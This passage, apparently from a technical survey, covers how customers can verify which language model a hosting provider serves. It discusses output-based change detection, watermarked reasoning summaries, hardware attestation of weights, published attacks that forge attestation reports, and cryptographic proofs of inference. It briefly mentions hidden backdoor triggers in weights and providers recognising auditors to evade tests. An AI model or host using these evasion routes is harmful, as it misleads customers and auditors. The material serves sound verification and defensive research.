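If the provider itself is suspected of replacing the model, the tester can only compare the interface's outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a tester who samples the model when its parameters are *θ*<sub>0</sub> and again later, when they are *θ*<sub>1</sub>, and must decide whether *θ*<sub>0</sub> = *θ*<sub>1</sub> without learning either. If the provider had already replaced the model before the first sample, later tests would not detect it, because the substitute would be the baseline.

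A tester can tell from the replies that something changed between two dates, but not whether it was the weights, because a new system prompt or serving program can have the same effect. A daily test at the 5% level would also raise about 18 false alarms a year on a service that never changed, so a monitor needs a much stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

Rotating the probes is also harder with a closed model. With an open model, the tester can use a new prompt every time by running it on the reference copy, but testing a closed model requires an earlier reply to the same prompt. The provider has therefore seen every useful probe at least once and may have logged it. The tester could instead compare general features, such as reply length or refusal rate, across fresh prompts of the same kind. This keeps the probes secret but makes small changes harder to detect. A provider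 that tunes a new version to give the old answers, the adversarial case that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, has a good chance of avoiding detection.

### A signature in the reasoning summary

A cooperating provider can make its model easier to recognise. Some services, including OpenAI's and Google's, hide a model's full reasoning but show users a short summary of it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a hidden statistical mark in that summary without changing the answer.

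Before the service opens, a trusted auditor uses a secret key to assign each model *m* its own set of words, *G*<sub>m</sub>. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words when it writes summaries. To check a summary *s* of *T* tokens later, the auditor counts the tokens that belong to the set, *C*<sub>m</sub>(*s*), and computes

*Z*<sub>m</sub>(*s*) = ( *C*<sub>m</sub>(*s*) − *μ*<sub>m</sub>(*T*) ) / *σ*<sub>m</sub>(*T*)

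where *μ*<sub>m</sub> and *σ*<sub>m</sub> are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. If genuine summaries contain 90 of the words on average, with a standard deviation of 7, a summary with 55 scores −5 and fails. The auditor can also compute the score for every enrolled model and see which fits best.

Unlike the other tests in this section, this test can provide evidence about a single reply, and it doesn't require special prompts that a host might recognise. It reliably detected swaps between model families and between sizes. By design, a quantised copy counts as the same model, and the paper treats precision as a separate check. Heavy rewriting of the summary weakens the mark.

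The scheme also requires a good deal of trust and cooperation. The provider must let the auditor prepare each model, must run the add-on while serving, and must not be able to extract the key or the word lists. The check covers only the summary, so a provider could pass by answering with a cheap model and having the advertised one write the summary. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that ties the answer to the advertised model, which the paper leaves to measures such as attestation.

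## Attested execution in trusted hardware

Output tests infer which model probably produced a set of replies. With remote attestation, the customer checks a signed statement from the machine before sending anything. Because quantised weights have a different hash, this check can reveal 8-bit copies of an open model, which output tests mostly miss. The host must cooperate by building the service around attestation from the moment the machine boots.

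*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the roles in attestation. The attester is the machine that makes claims about itself, called evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with expected values, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches to the verifier that the hardware measures and signs correctly, and a reference value provider supplies the verifier with the expected measurements. One party can hold several roles, so a customer whose own software checks the evidence is both verifier and relying party.

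### From boot to reply

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes how the company serves open models from attested machines. Each model runs in a confidential virtual machine (VM), a trusted execution environment that holds a whole virtual computer. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory to prevent the host's staff and the hypervisor (the software that runs the VM) from reading it.

When the VM starts, the CPU measures the first code to run, the firmware. To measure something means to hash it and record the result. The CPU also measures the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the line of settings that the kernel receives at startup. Chips commonly keep such a record as a single value *M* and update it for each component:

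*M*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*M*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *H*(component))

Software can add to *M* but can't set it, so a malicious component can't erase the record of itself that an earlier component made before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues call this layered attestation.

The weights aren't part of this measurement, because the machine loads them from disk after it has booted. As Tinfoil (2026) explains in a post on proving which model is running, its solution is to measure the hash that the weights should have, together with the code that enforces it. A tool called Modelwrap takes the weights from a stated commit on Hugging Face, packs them into a read-only disk image, splits the image into blocks of 4 KB and builds a Merkle tree over the blocks. The root hash goes into a public configuration file, which also names the serving software. The hash of that file goes into the kernel's settings, which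 the CPU measures. Each item in this chain fixes the one before it:

weights → root hash → configuration file → kernel settings → *M*

When the serving program reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes each block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the block. Because dm-verity checks every read, a host can't pass an initial check with the right disk and then change its contents. The tree makes the image about 0.8% larger, and loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer. Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, and the model runs at full speed.

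The GPU does most of the calculation, so it needs its own check. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode and sign reports about their own state. At Tinfoil, the VM checks each GPU's report as it boots, and stops if one fails. In the terms of RFC 9334, the machine is a composite device and the VM is its lead attester, which communicates with outside parties. The client receives only the CPU's report and relies on the measured boot code to have checked the GPUs. A client can also check both the CPU and GPU reports itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes this arrangement for machines with Intel CPUs.

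The VM also generates a key pair, and the private key never leaves its memory. The CPU's statement has a small field that software in the VM can fill with data of its choice. It can put in a hash of the public key and of a nonce, a random number that the client has just made up:

statement = Sign<sub>chip</sub>( *M*, firmware version, *H*(public key ‖ nonce) )

The field can also identify an individual service within a VM. A statement normally covers the whole VM, which is a problem for a host that wants to run several services in one. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the service's identity into the field, and the hardware signs it again for each request.

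The client then makes four checks:

1. The signature on the statement leads, through a chain of certificates, to a root certificate of the chip maker that the client already holds.
2. The chip's security firmware is a version that the maker still considers safe.
3. *M* equals the expected measurement. At Tinfoil, an automated build on GitHub computes the expected value from the public configuration file, signs it and enters it in Sigstore's public log.
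4. The nonce is the one the client sent, and the key in the statement is the key that the server uses on the connection.

Each way of cheating fails at a different point.

| What the host swaps | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The weights on the disk, with the old root hash left in place | dm-verity refuses the changed blocks, so the model doesn't load |
| The weights and the root hash | The configuration file has a new hash, so *M* differs from the expected value |
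| The serving software | *M* differs from the expected value |
| A fresh statement for an old one | The old statement has the wrong nonce |
| The attested machine for another one with its own key | The key on the connection isn't the key in the statement |
| The chip's signature for one made in software | The certificates don't lead to the chip maker |

A host could also leave the GPU in its ordinary mode, but then the measured boot code would stop the VM.

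The checks that Tinfoil documents for its client don't include a nonce. The key provides much of the same protection, because anyone who replays an old statement also needs the matching private key, which exists only in the memory of the VM that generated it. A nonce would also prove that the VM made the statement after the client asked for it.

After the checks, the client sends its prompt over an encrypted TLS connection that ends inside the VM. Only the holder of the attested private key can complete that connection, so the reply comes from the software that the CPU measured. This convinces the client but nobody else. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same session keys, so a dishonest customer could have made up the transcript. If the reply may have to convince an auditor or a court, software in the VM should also sign it with an attested key:

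*σ* = Sign<sub>sk</sub>( *H*(request) ‖ *H*(reply) )

The customer stores *σ* with the CPU's statement. Anyone can later check that the key in the statement signed this reply to this request.

A matching measurement lets customers identify the exact weights only if those weights are public. Anyone can download the same Hugging Face commit of an open model, run Modelwrap and compare the root hash. If the weights are secret, customers can see only that the hash hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues propose a similar rule for proprietary models, in which the name becomes an alias for one hash and the attested program checks that hash every time it loads the model. The name then has referential stability with respect to the weights, even though outsiders never learn what they are.

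### What it costs

Cai and colleagues measured how much the trusted setup slowed Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. With one request at a time, throughput fell 15%, from 117 tokens a second to 99. With 64 requests at once, it fell about 3%, from 971 to 943. The wait for the first token was 9% longer with one request and 16% longer with 64, though in both cases the difference was only 6 to 11 milliseconds.

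Newer tests use larger models on several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on up to eight B200 GPUs. They switched confidential mode on and off on the same host and changed nothing else. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on Tinfoil's site, reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1, a model with 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s.

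| Test | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, one request | 1 H100 | 15.4% less throughput |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, 64 requests | 1 H100 | 2.9% less throughput |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma, GLM-5.1, ordinary serving | 8 H200 | 6.7% slower |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma, GLM-5.1, with tools that read the model's internal state | 8 H200 | 33.4% slower |
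| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200 | about 1.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | about 3% less throughput |

Tinfoil sells attested services, so it has an interest in reporting a low performance loss, and Confidential.ai presumably does too. But the academic test by Cai and colleagues also found a loss of only a few percent on a busy server.

The large differences arise because confidential mode slows communication far more than calculation. The GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the machine has to encrypt what passes between the CPU and the GPU. The CPU normally sends the GPU a separate command for each operation. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

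To measure how this affects a model, they wrote a small program that imitates one, with about 181 commands for each step of text generation. In confidential mode, a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6, or 2.41 times as long. They attribute the slowdown to the extra 12 microseconds per command, but 181 of those account for only 2.2 of the 3.8 added milliseconds, so something else must have caused the rest. However, they call 12 microseconds a minimum, and measured about 31 on an eight-GPU machine.

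Serving software can avoid most of this by recording the commands for a whole step once and replaying them with a single command, a technique NVIDIA calls CUDA Graphs. With recording, a step of the imitation model took 1.04 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. Running a real model on one GPU, unmodified SGLang without recording lost about 35 to 39% of its throughput. With full recording and patches for confidential mode, the loss was under 1%.

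The same mechanism explains the high overhead in the GLM-5.1 run. The tools that copy out the model's internal state only work when the CPU issues every command separately, so the server had to switch the recording off. In a parallel test on another model with the recording off, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added an overhead of 33.1% without these tools and 38.3% with them. Most of the overhead therefore came from switching the recording off.

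When several GPUs share a model, confidential mode also encrypts the data they exchange. The slowdown depends on how much of each step the GPUs spend exchanging data. Asad and Grunseid found that four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with about half the slowdown from confidential mode, so a host may do better to use fewer GPUs per model. Training involves much more exchange, and confidential mode slowed it by 10 to 13% on eight GPUs.

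Other tests from 2026 differ on how the slowdown changes with load. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the slowdown was large for small batches and short inputs and shrank as they grew, which fits the result from Cai and colleagues. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput, and the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode. A host planning capacity would have to measure the slowdown on its own traffic. *EnclaveX* also found that its own software, which handles attestation and does not otherwise affect the model, added no slowdown to a confidential VM. The slowdown seems to come from the encryption, and customers checking attestation statements add little to it.

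The largest setup in these tests had eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation time, the slower startup of a confidential VM, or transfers between hosts, which they describe as structurally harder in confidential mode. Public measurements seem to be lacking for rack-scale systems, which join dozens of GPUs, so a provider whose model spans a rack can't assume it would lose only 3%.

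### Whom the proof is for

Attestation can convince the user, the owner of the weights or both. One example in *RFC 9334* is a manufacturer that ships a secret model on its devices and releases the decryption key only to a device that passes attestation. The relying party here is the model's owner, and the device's user learns nothing about which model it runs. Several well-known designs for hosted models are closer to this example than to a proof for users.

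Tinfoil's service gives the user evidence of the model's identity indirectly. A customer normally connects to a router, which runs in a separate confidential VM from the model. The client verifies the router, which then verifies the models. The router's program contains a fixed list that pairs each model name with a public code repository, so Tinfoil can't point a name at a different repository without changing the router's measurement. For each model VM, the router looks up the latest release in that repository, finds the expected measurement in Sigstore's log and compares it with the VM's measurement. It repeats the check periodically and stops using any VM whose attestation has expired.

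Because the router accepts the latest release, Tinfoil can publish a new release with different weights without changing the router's own measurement. The change would leave a public record, but a customer who checks only the router wouldn't notice it. A customer who needs a fixed version also has to check which release produced each reply. The router publishes a list of the VMs it has admitted, with the release and expected measurement for each, and every reply has a header identifying the VM that produced it. By saving both the list and the header, the customer can trace a reply to its release and then to the root hash of the weights.

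The header is less reliable when the customer's requests pass through an intermediary, such as a company's own server that adds billing. Tinfoil's software then encrypts the body of each message to an attested key but leaves the headers readable so that the intermediary can route the message. The intermediary can't read the reply, but it could presumably change the VM name in the header, so a customer who relies on that name is safer connecting directly.

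A Microsoft Azure service appears to cover more of the configuration. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service runs a language model inside a confidential VM and publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Including the system prompt is useful because customers could then detect a change like the one to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026. However, if the policy approves several versions at once, a successful check shows only that one of them was running.

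Apple built Private Cloud Compute for iPhone, iPad and Mac requests that need a larger model than the device can run. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system with no remote login or general logging. Apple enters the measurement of every production software image in a public append-only log and promises to publish the image itself within 90 days of the log entry or when the update becomes available, whichever is sooner. Before sending a request, a device checks that the server's attested measurement matches a release in the log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it.

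This check protects the user's data. It assures users that the server runs software researchers can inspect, and that this software cannot keep or leak their requests. Apple protects the model files against tampering in the same way as the code, but its announcement doesn't give users a model hash to compare with a published evaluation. The research tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let outsiders run a release on their own Mac with demonstration models, so they can study the software without the production weights.

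Apple's design does have one feature that would help with model identity. Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address, and they carry a single-use credential that doesn't reveal who the user is. Apple included this so that an attacker who takes over one server can't steer a particular person's requests to it. It would also make it hard for a host to defeat most of the output tests by recognising an auditor and serving them a better model than everyone else gets. The software that answers a request could still identify the auditor from its content, but that software is in the public log.

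Apple also makes the chips, operates the servers and publishes the expected measurements, so in RFC 9334's terms it is endorser, attester and reference value provider. At Tinfoil, by contrast, AMD or Intel vouches for a CPU in a service run by another company. Users of Apple's service therefore have to trust the process by which Apple certifies its own servers. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. The accounting firm Ernst & Young has examined management's claims about the controls over this process for the year to April 2026, and Apple (2026) has published the firm's report.

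Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) is a research sketch, not a description of a finished service. To also support accelerators without full confidential computing, the design puts a small program, the loader, in a separate VM between the accelerator and the rest of the serving software. The weights stay encrypted until they reach the loader. Anthropic's API server has to decrypt each prompt to process it, then encrypts it again before passing it on. The loader decrypts both the weights and the prompts and sends them to the accelerator. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed the code.

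A security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM) measures the loader's boot. A keyserver compares the measurement with the expected value and releases the decryption keys only if they match. Because the keyserver both verifies the measurement and acts on the result, the proof never has to reach the user. Anthropic relies on its cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the physical machines, because the methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator weren't yet well established.

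The design protects users' data and Anthropic's weights, but it would be a poor basis for identifying the model. Most of the serving software is outside the loader, so Anthropic can change it often without affecting the attestation. The loader is also designed not to depend on the model's architecture, so its measurement could be the same whether it runs a large Claude model or a small one. The keyserver could narrow down which model is running if each model's weights had their own key, because a record of the keys it released would show which weights a loader could decrypt. Anthropic doesn't propose this, though it is exploring keyservers that other parties would run.

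*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), the longer paper behind the sketch, has the same priorities. It treats protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate goals. The model's owner must be able to confirm that only authorised software handles the weights. The corresponding check for users is optional, and without it they have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. Even with it, users can confirm only that the software is a genuine inference system that keeps data private, not that a particular version of a model is answering.

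Attestation can let an outsider identify a model while its owner keeps the weights secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a "verifiable clean room" for auditing secret models. The AI company supplies its encrypted weights, the auditor supplies test questions and code, and both check the attestation before the tests run inside the protected machine. The auditor receives the results but not the weights. The attestation can also give the auditor a hash of the tested model. If the company's public service later attests the same hash, the auditor can show that customers are using the tested weights. If the service attests nothing, the auditor knows which weights were tested but not whether anyone else is using them.

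## What a valid hardware attestation does not show

All four of the client's checks can pass on a machine that is running something else. The designers of trusted execution environments mainly wanted to protect against a hostile operating system or hypervisor. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks. A company that rents a server and worries about hackers can accept that exclusion. It is a bigger problem for a customer who doubts that the provider runs the advertised model, because the provider, or a data centre working for it, physically controls the machine.

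### Physical access

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that require access to a server's memory hardware. They affect three products that encrypt memory: Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Products affected | Guarantee that failed | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
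| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Confidentiality and integrity of memory | SGX attestation keys within reach |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Confidentiality | SGX attestation key recovered |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory; Nvidia GPUs indirectly | Confidentiality | Attestation keys recovered, some from fully updated machines |
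| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX, Intel Scalable SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Freshness, the assurance that memory holds the latest data | On TDX, valid reports with a false measurement |

To pass off a cheaper model, a host needs a valid statement about software it isn't running, not its customers' secrets, so the last column matters most here. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that someone with the key WireTap recovers can pose as genuine SGX hardware. TEE.fail extended the problem to GPUs. The researchers wrote on their website that attestation keys taken from CPUs could undermine Nvidia's confidential mode and let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A host could use a key from one server to sign statements for many ordinary servers, and a client couldn't distinguish these signatures from real ones.

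In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started a TDX virtual machine with software of their own choosing and, without needing a stolen key, got the platform to issue a valid report containing the measurement of a trusted virtual machine, which is what a dishonest host would want. TDX's optional, stronger memory mode blocks some of their other results but not this one. The effect on AMD's product is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

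Intel and AMD have repeatedly treated these physical attacks as out of scope. Intel said WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and declined to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. It recommended an optional integrity feature on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fixes for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope. Both companies responded to DDRop in the same way.

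Nvidia's response is harder to trace. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that Nvidia learnt of TEE.fail in June 2025, acknowledged it and was preparing a statement. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) makes an exception to AMD's own rule by listing fixes for a different attack that requires physical access, while still placing that attack outside the threat model.

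The two chip makers are being consistent, since they never promised to stop someone with access to the motherboard. But the attacks are inexpensive. The parts for DDRop cost $159, and the equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000. A host that charges for a large model but serves a small one could soon save more than that. The attacks also require skill and deliberate forgery, and probably the silence of several employees. Attestation therefore remains good evidence that ordinary drift has not occurred, because an engineer who changes a setting by mistake doesn't forge a measurement to hide it.

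One remedy is to prove where the machine is, or at least who controls it. Intel advises relying parties to check how well a platform is physically protected, and notes that owners can show which machines are theirs by identifying the certificates they hold. A client could accept only the certificates listed for one data centre, which would stop a host from using a key taken from a server elsewhere.

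The list helps only if the client trusts whoever runs the data centre. An AI company that rents its machines from a large cloud provider would need someone at that provider to help with the forgery. If the company owns the data centre, the list contains only its own machines, and it needs no outside help. Even an honest owner may not be enough. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as other risks.

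*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, says that attestation alone would probably not suffice in a data centre controlled by an adversary with a state's resources. It recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks or at least detect and record them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose also checking each chip's chain of custody from the factory. They say that engineers still have to design suitable tamper-proof enclosures.

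### Flaws in software and old firmware

Some forgeries don't require physical access to the machine. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that an attacker who controls only a server's software could read and change the memory of an SEV-SNP virtual machine and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack, called Fabricked, succeeded every time. SEV-SNP's threat model covers attacks like this one, so AMD fixes the flaws behind them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives this flaw a severity of 5.9 out of 10, so a customer who reads only about critical flaws would miss it.

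*Mior* (2026) presents a related attack that can also forge valid reports. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's startup software), which a provider normally has. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD's first fix for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, and the attack became public in November. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers can't install the fix or the firmware themselves, so they depend on the provider they are checking to do it.

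The same page describes StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026 that lets a malicious host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. A measurement taken at startup wouldn't record code that arrives later, so a genuine attestation report could fail to describe what the machine is doing.

The client's defence against known flaws is to reject old firmware, which works only if a machine can't lie about its version. AMD designed SEV-SNP to prevent such lies. Each chip holds a secret root value, and the startup process derives a secret *s*<sub>v</sub> for firmware version *v* by repeated hashing:

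*s*<sub>v−1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>v</sub>)

Firmware at version 10 receives the secret *s*<sub>10</sub>. It can hash this to get *s*<sub>9</sub> but can't compute *s*<sub>11</sub>, because that would mean reversing the hash. The chip's signing key depends on these secrets, so an attacker who takes over version 10 can sign as version 9 but not as version 11.

The scheme fails if the root value leaks, because anyone who has it can compute every secret below it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root value using only software on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. A report that lists the newest version for a Milan chip is therefore weak evidence that the chip runs it. A cautious client would stop accepting Milan chips, since requiring a newer version doesn't help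 when the reported version can be forged.

For other chips, a minimum version is still worth setting, although it is hard to choose. If it is too high, the client rejects honest servers whose makers haven't yet released the update. A single version number also may not show whether a fix is installed. In AMD's August 2026 list, the update for Milan left the bootloader's version number unchanged, and AMD provides a separate status bit for customers to check.

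A newly discovered flaw also affects evidence that a customer has already stored. Suppose a customer saves a signed reply in June, and in November researchers show how to forge reports from that type of chip. A court can no longer be sure that the reply is real or that it dates from June. If the customer entered the reply's hash in a public log in June, the log shows that the reply existed before the disclosure, but someone may already have known about the flaw by then.

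### What the measurement leaves out

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation report covers only the software inside the measured boundary. A provider may run its filters, retrieval and routing on other machines. In Anthropic's research sketch, for example, the API server that decrypts each prompt is outside the attested loader. A server in that position could add an instruction to the prompt, and one on the return path could replace the model's answer.

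Moving the router and filters inside the boundary closes this gap, but the provider then has to publish a new expected measurement every time it changes a filter, and may have to let outsiders inspect rules it would prefer to keep secret. An easier remedy is to sign the hashes of the request and reply, as described earlier. If a server on the way added "keep answers under 50 words", the signed hash wouldn't match the hash of the request the customer sent. But if an outside filter blocks the reply, the customer has no signature to compare and may be unable to tell the block from a network fault.

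The software inside the boundary also may not run the claimed model. A measurement is only a hash of that software, so a customer who accepts the value the provider published learns only that the provider is running the program that matches it. That program could forward every prompt to an ordinary server, receive an answer from a cheap model and sign it, and all four checks would still pass.

The remedy is to publish source code that others can rebuild. Ristea and Mavroudis explain that with a reproducible build, the same source and build setup always produce bit-for-bit identical files, so anyone can compile the code and compare the hash with the attested one. Without a reproducible build, customers have to trust whoever ran the build, which for Tinfoil is an automated service on GitHub. A public log would also expose a special release prepared for one customer.

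Someone still has to read the code, and an operating system and its serving software run to millions of lines. If everyone rebuilds the program with the same faulty compiler, they all get the same faulty result. A release log records harmful releases as well as good ones. These checks don't help with the weights, because nobody can tell by reading billions of numbers whether a rare phrase triggers a hidden behaviour in the model.

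The program may also fetch part of its configuration from the provider's server after it starts, such as a system prompt, a filter threshold or a small add-on to the weights. The measurement covers the code that downloads these files but not their contents, so a new system prompt would not change the measurement.

A provider can prevent this by putting a hash of each file in the measured configuration and making the program refuse anything else, as Tinfoil does with weights. Where the hardware allows it, the program could instead add each file's hash to the record *M* as it loads the file, then request a new signed report. The client then needs an expected value for every permitted combination of files. Neither method works well for material that differs with each request, such as search results or tool output. Customers who need to reconstruct an answer have to keep that material themselves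 or have the virtual machine sign it along with the reply.

### Unattested machines

An attestation report describes only the machine that produced it, and a provider may have thousands of others. The provider could send customers who check attestation to protected machines and everyone else to a cheaper model. It might also have an innocent reason to attest only some machines. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that current confidential computing is typically unsuitable for serving the largest models at scale, so a provider might attest its smaller models and run its largest on ordinary servers.

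Customers can protect themselves by refusing unattested replies. Their software checks a key before encrypting each prompt to it, so that no other machine can read the prompt, and stops if the check fails. Developers may be tempted to let the program continue over an ordinary connection instead, because an outage annoys users immediately and a substituted model might never be noticed. A host that knew of this fallback could trigger it by making attestation fail.

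Refusing unattested replies protects only the customer who does it. An auditor whose own requests all reached attested machines can't conclude that the public gets the same model. In their work on agreements between states, Baker and colleagues distinguish verifying that declared uses of AI chips are accurate from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. Attestation helps with the first. For the second, they suggest methods such as comparing the computing work a data centre reports with its power consumption. An ordinary customer can't make that comparison, so a claim about all users needs either inspections or a requirement that every user's software refuse unattested replies.

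### The manufacturer

The client's first check ends at a root certificate from the chip maker. Anyone who controls the corresponding key could certify a chip that doesn't exist, and every client would accept the certificate. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists the need to trust the hardware's designer, its manufacturer and their handling of keys among the drawbacks of this approach. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure. Apple comes close to having that control with Private Cloud Compute.

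A chipmaker can also make mistakes. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An attacker could use this flaw to load malicious microcode on a machine with SEV-SNP.

Using several vendors reduces this dependence if no check relies on another. A server with an Intel CPU and Nvidia GPUs already involves two makers, but TEE.fail showed that keys from the CPU could undermine the GPU's protection, so the customer's two signatures shared a single point of failure. A stronger arrangement would be to run a sample of requests on two machines, one with an Intel CPU and one with an AMD CPU, and compare the replies. With the same GPUs and deterministic kernels, the replies should match exactly. The provider would pay twice for the sampled requests,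 and DDRop shows that two makers can share a weakness, since neither Intel's nor AMD's memory encryption guarantees freshness.

Baker and colleagues look for independent evidence outside the chip. Their six layers of verification include separate devices on the network, power sensors, interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. That would be excessive for someone buying a chatbot, but staff who can report a swapped model are useful to any large customer, and a forged certificate would not affect their reports. Open hardware designs are another possibility, but confirming that the chip in the server matches the published design is still an unsolved problem.

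### Conclusions a client can draw

The left-hand column below assumes that the hardware's keys are safe and that nobody has forged the report.

| After a passing check, a client may conclude that | But may not conclude that |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip of a stated make signed the report | Nobody with access to the machine has tampered with it |
| The virtual machine started with software that has the expected measurement | The software is safe, or anyone has read it |
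| The weights match a certain hash, if the measured software enforces that hash | These are the weights in a published evaluation, unless the evaluation gives the same hash |
| The machine received the request as sent and the client received the reply as written, if the signed hashes match | The machine used no prompts, settings or add-ons that it fetched after starting |
| The firmware reported a version that the maker still supports | Nobody has found a way to forge reports for that version |
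| This reply came from an attested machine | Other customers' replies do, or this customer's will tomorrow |

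## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced the output

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a customer verify how a reply was computed without trusting the chip maker or the people with access to the server. The provider supplies a mathematical argument that the reply follows from certain weights and a certain prompt, and the customer checks it on an ordinary computer. A stolen attestation key doesn't help anyone forge the proof. However, making the proof takes far more computing than generating the reply.

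### Commit, prove, verify

A provider publishes a commitment to the weights once per model. After a reply, it runs a program called the prover, which produces a proof from the weights, the prompt and the reply. The customer then runs a second program, the verifier, on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. The verifier accepts or rejects the proof without needing the weights.

A proof system is complete if the verifier accepts every proof that an honest provider makes of a true statement. It is sound if the verifier almost never accepts a false statement, however the provider constructs the proof. It is zero-knowledge if the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. More exactly, someone without the weights could produce data that looks just like a real proof, so real proofs can't contain information about the weights. Cryptographers call a short, quickly checked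 proof with these properties a zkSNARK, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives soundness figures for MoonMath.ai's prover for open models, also called Sable. A cheating prover has at most a 2<sup>−103</sup> chance of success per attempt. Even after 2<sup>60</sup> attempts, about a billion billion, the chance would be at most 2<sup>−43</sup>, or about one in nine trillion.

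Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals random pieces of an encoded copy of the weights so that the verifier can check them, and after about 19,000 proofs a customer could reconstruct every weight by solving linear equations. This is harmless if the weights are public, but it would expose a secret model.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a verifier needs a way to check a product that is much cheaper than computing it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one in the 1970s. Take

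*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

The correct product *AB* is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a cheating prover claims *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors.

With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* = (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93), but *Cr* = (41, 94). The second entries differ, so the verifier rejects *C*. With *r* = (1, 0), *Br* = (5, 7), and both *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* equal (19, 43). The verifier misses the error because it is in the second column of *C*, which is multiplied by the zero in *r*.

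If the verifier picks each entry of *r* from 0 and 1 at random, it misses this error half the time. Twenty independent tries reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. The verifier can also pick the entries from a larger range. Proof systems usually calculate modulo a prime *p*, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*, and let each entry be any number from 0 to *p* − 1. The verifier then misses the error only if the second entry is 0, which has a probability of 1/*p*. For any false product, the probability of missing the error is at most 1/*p*, and Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion.

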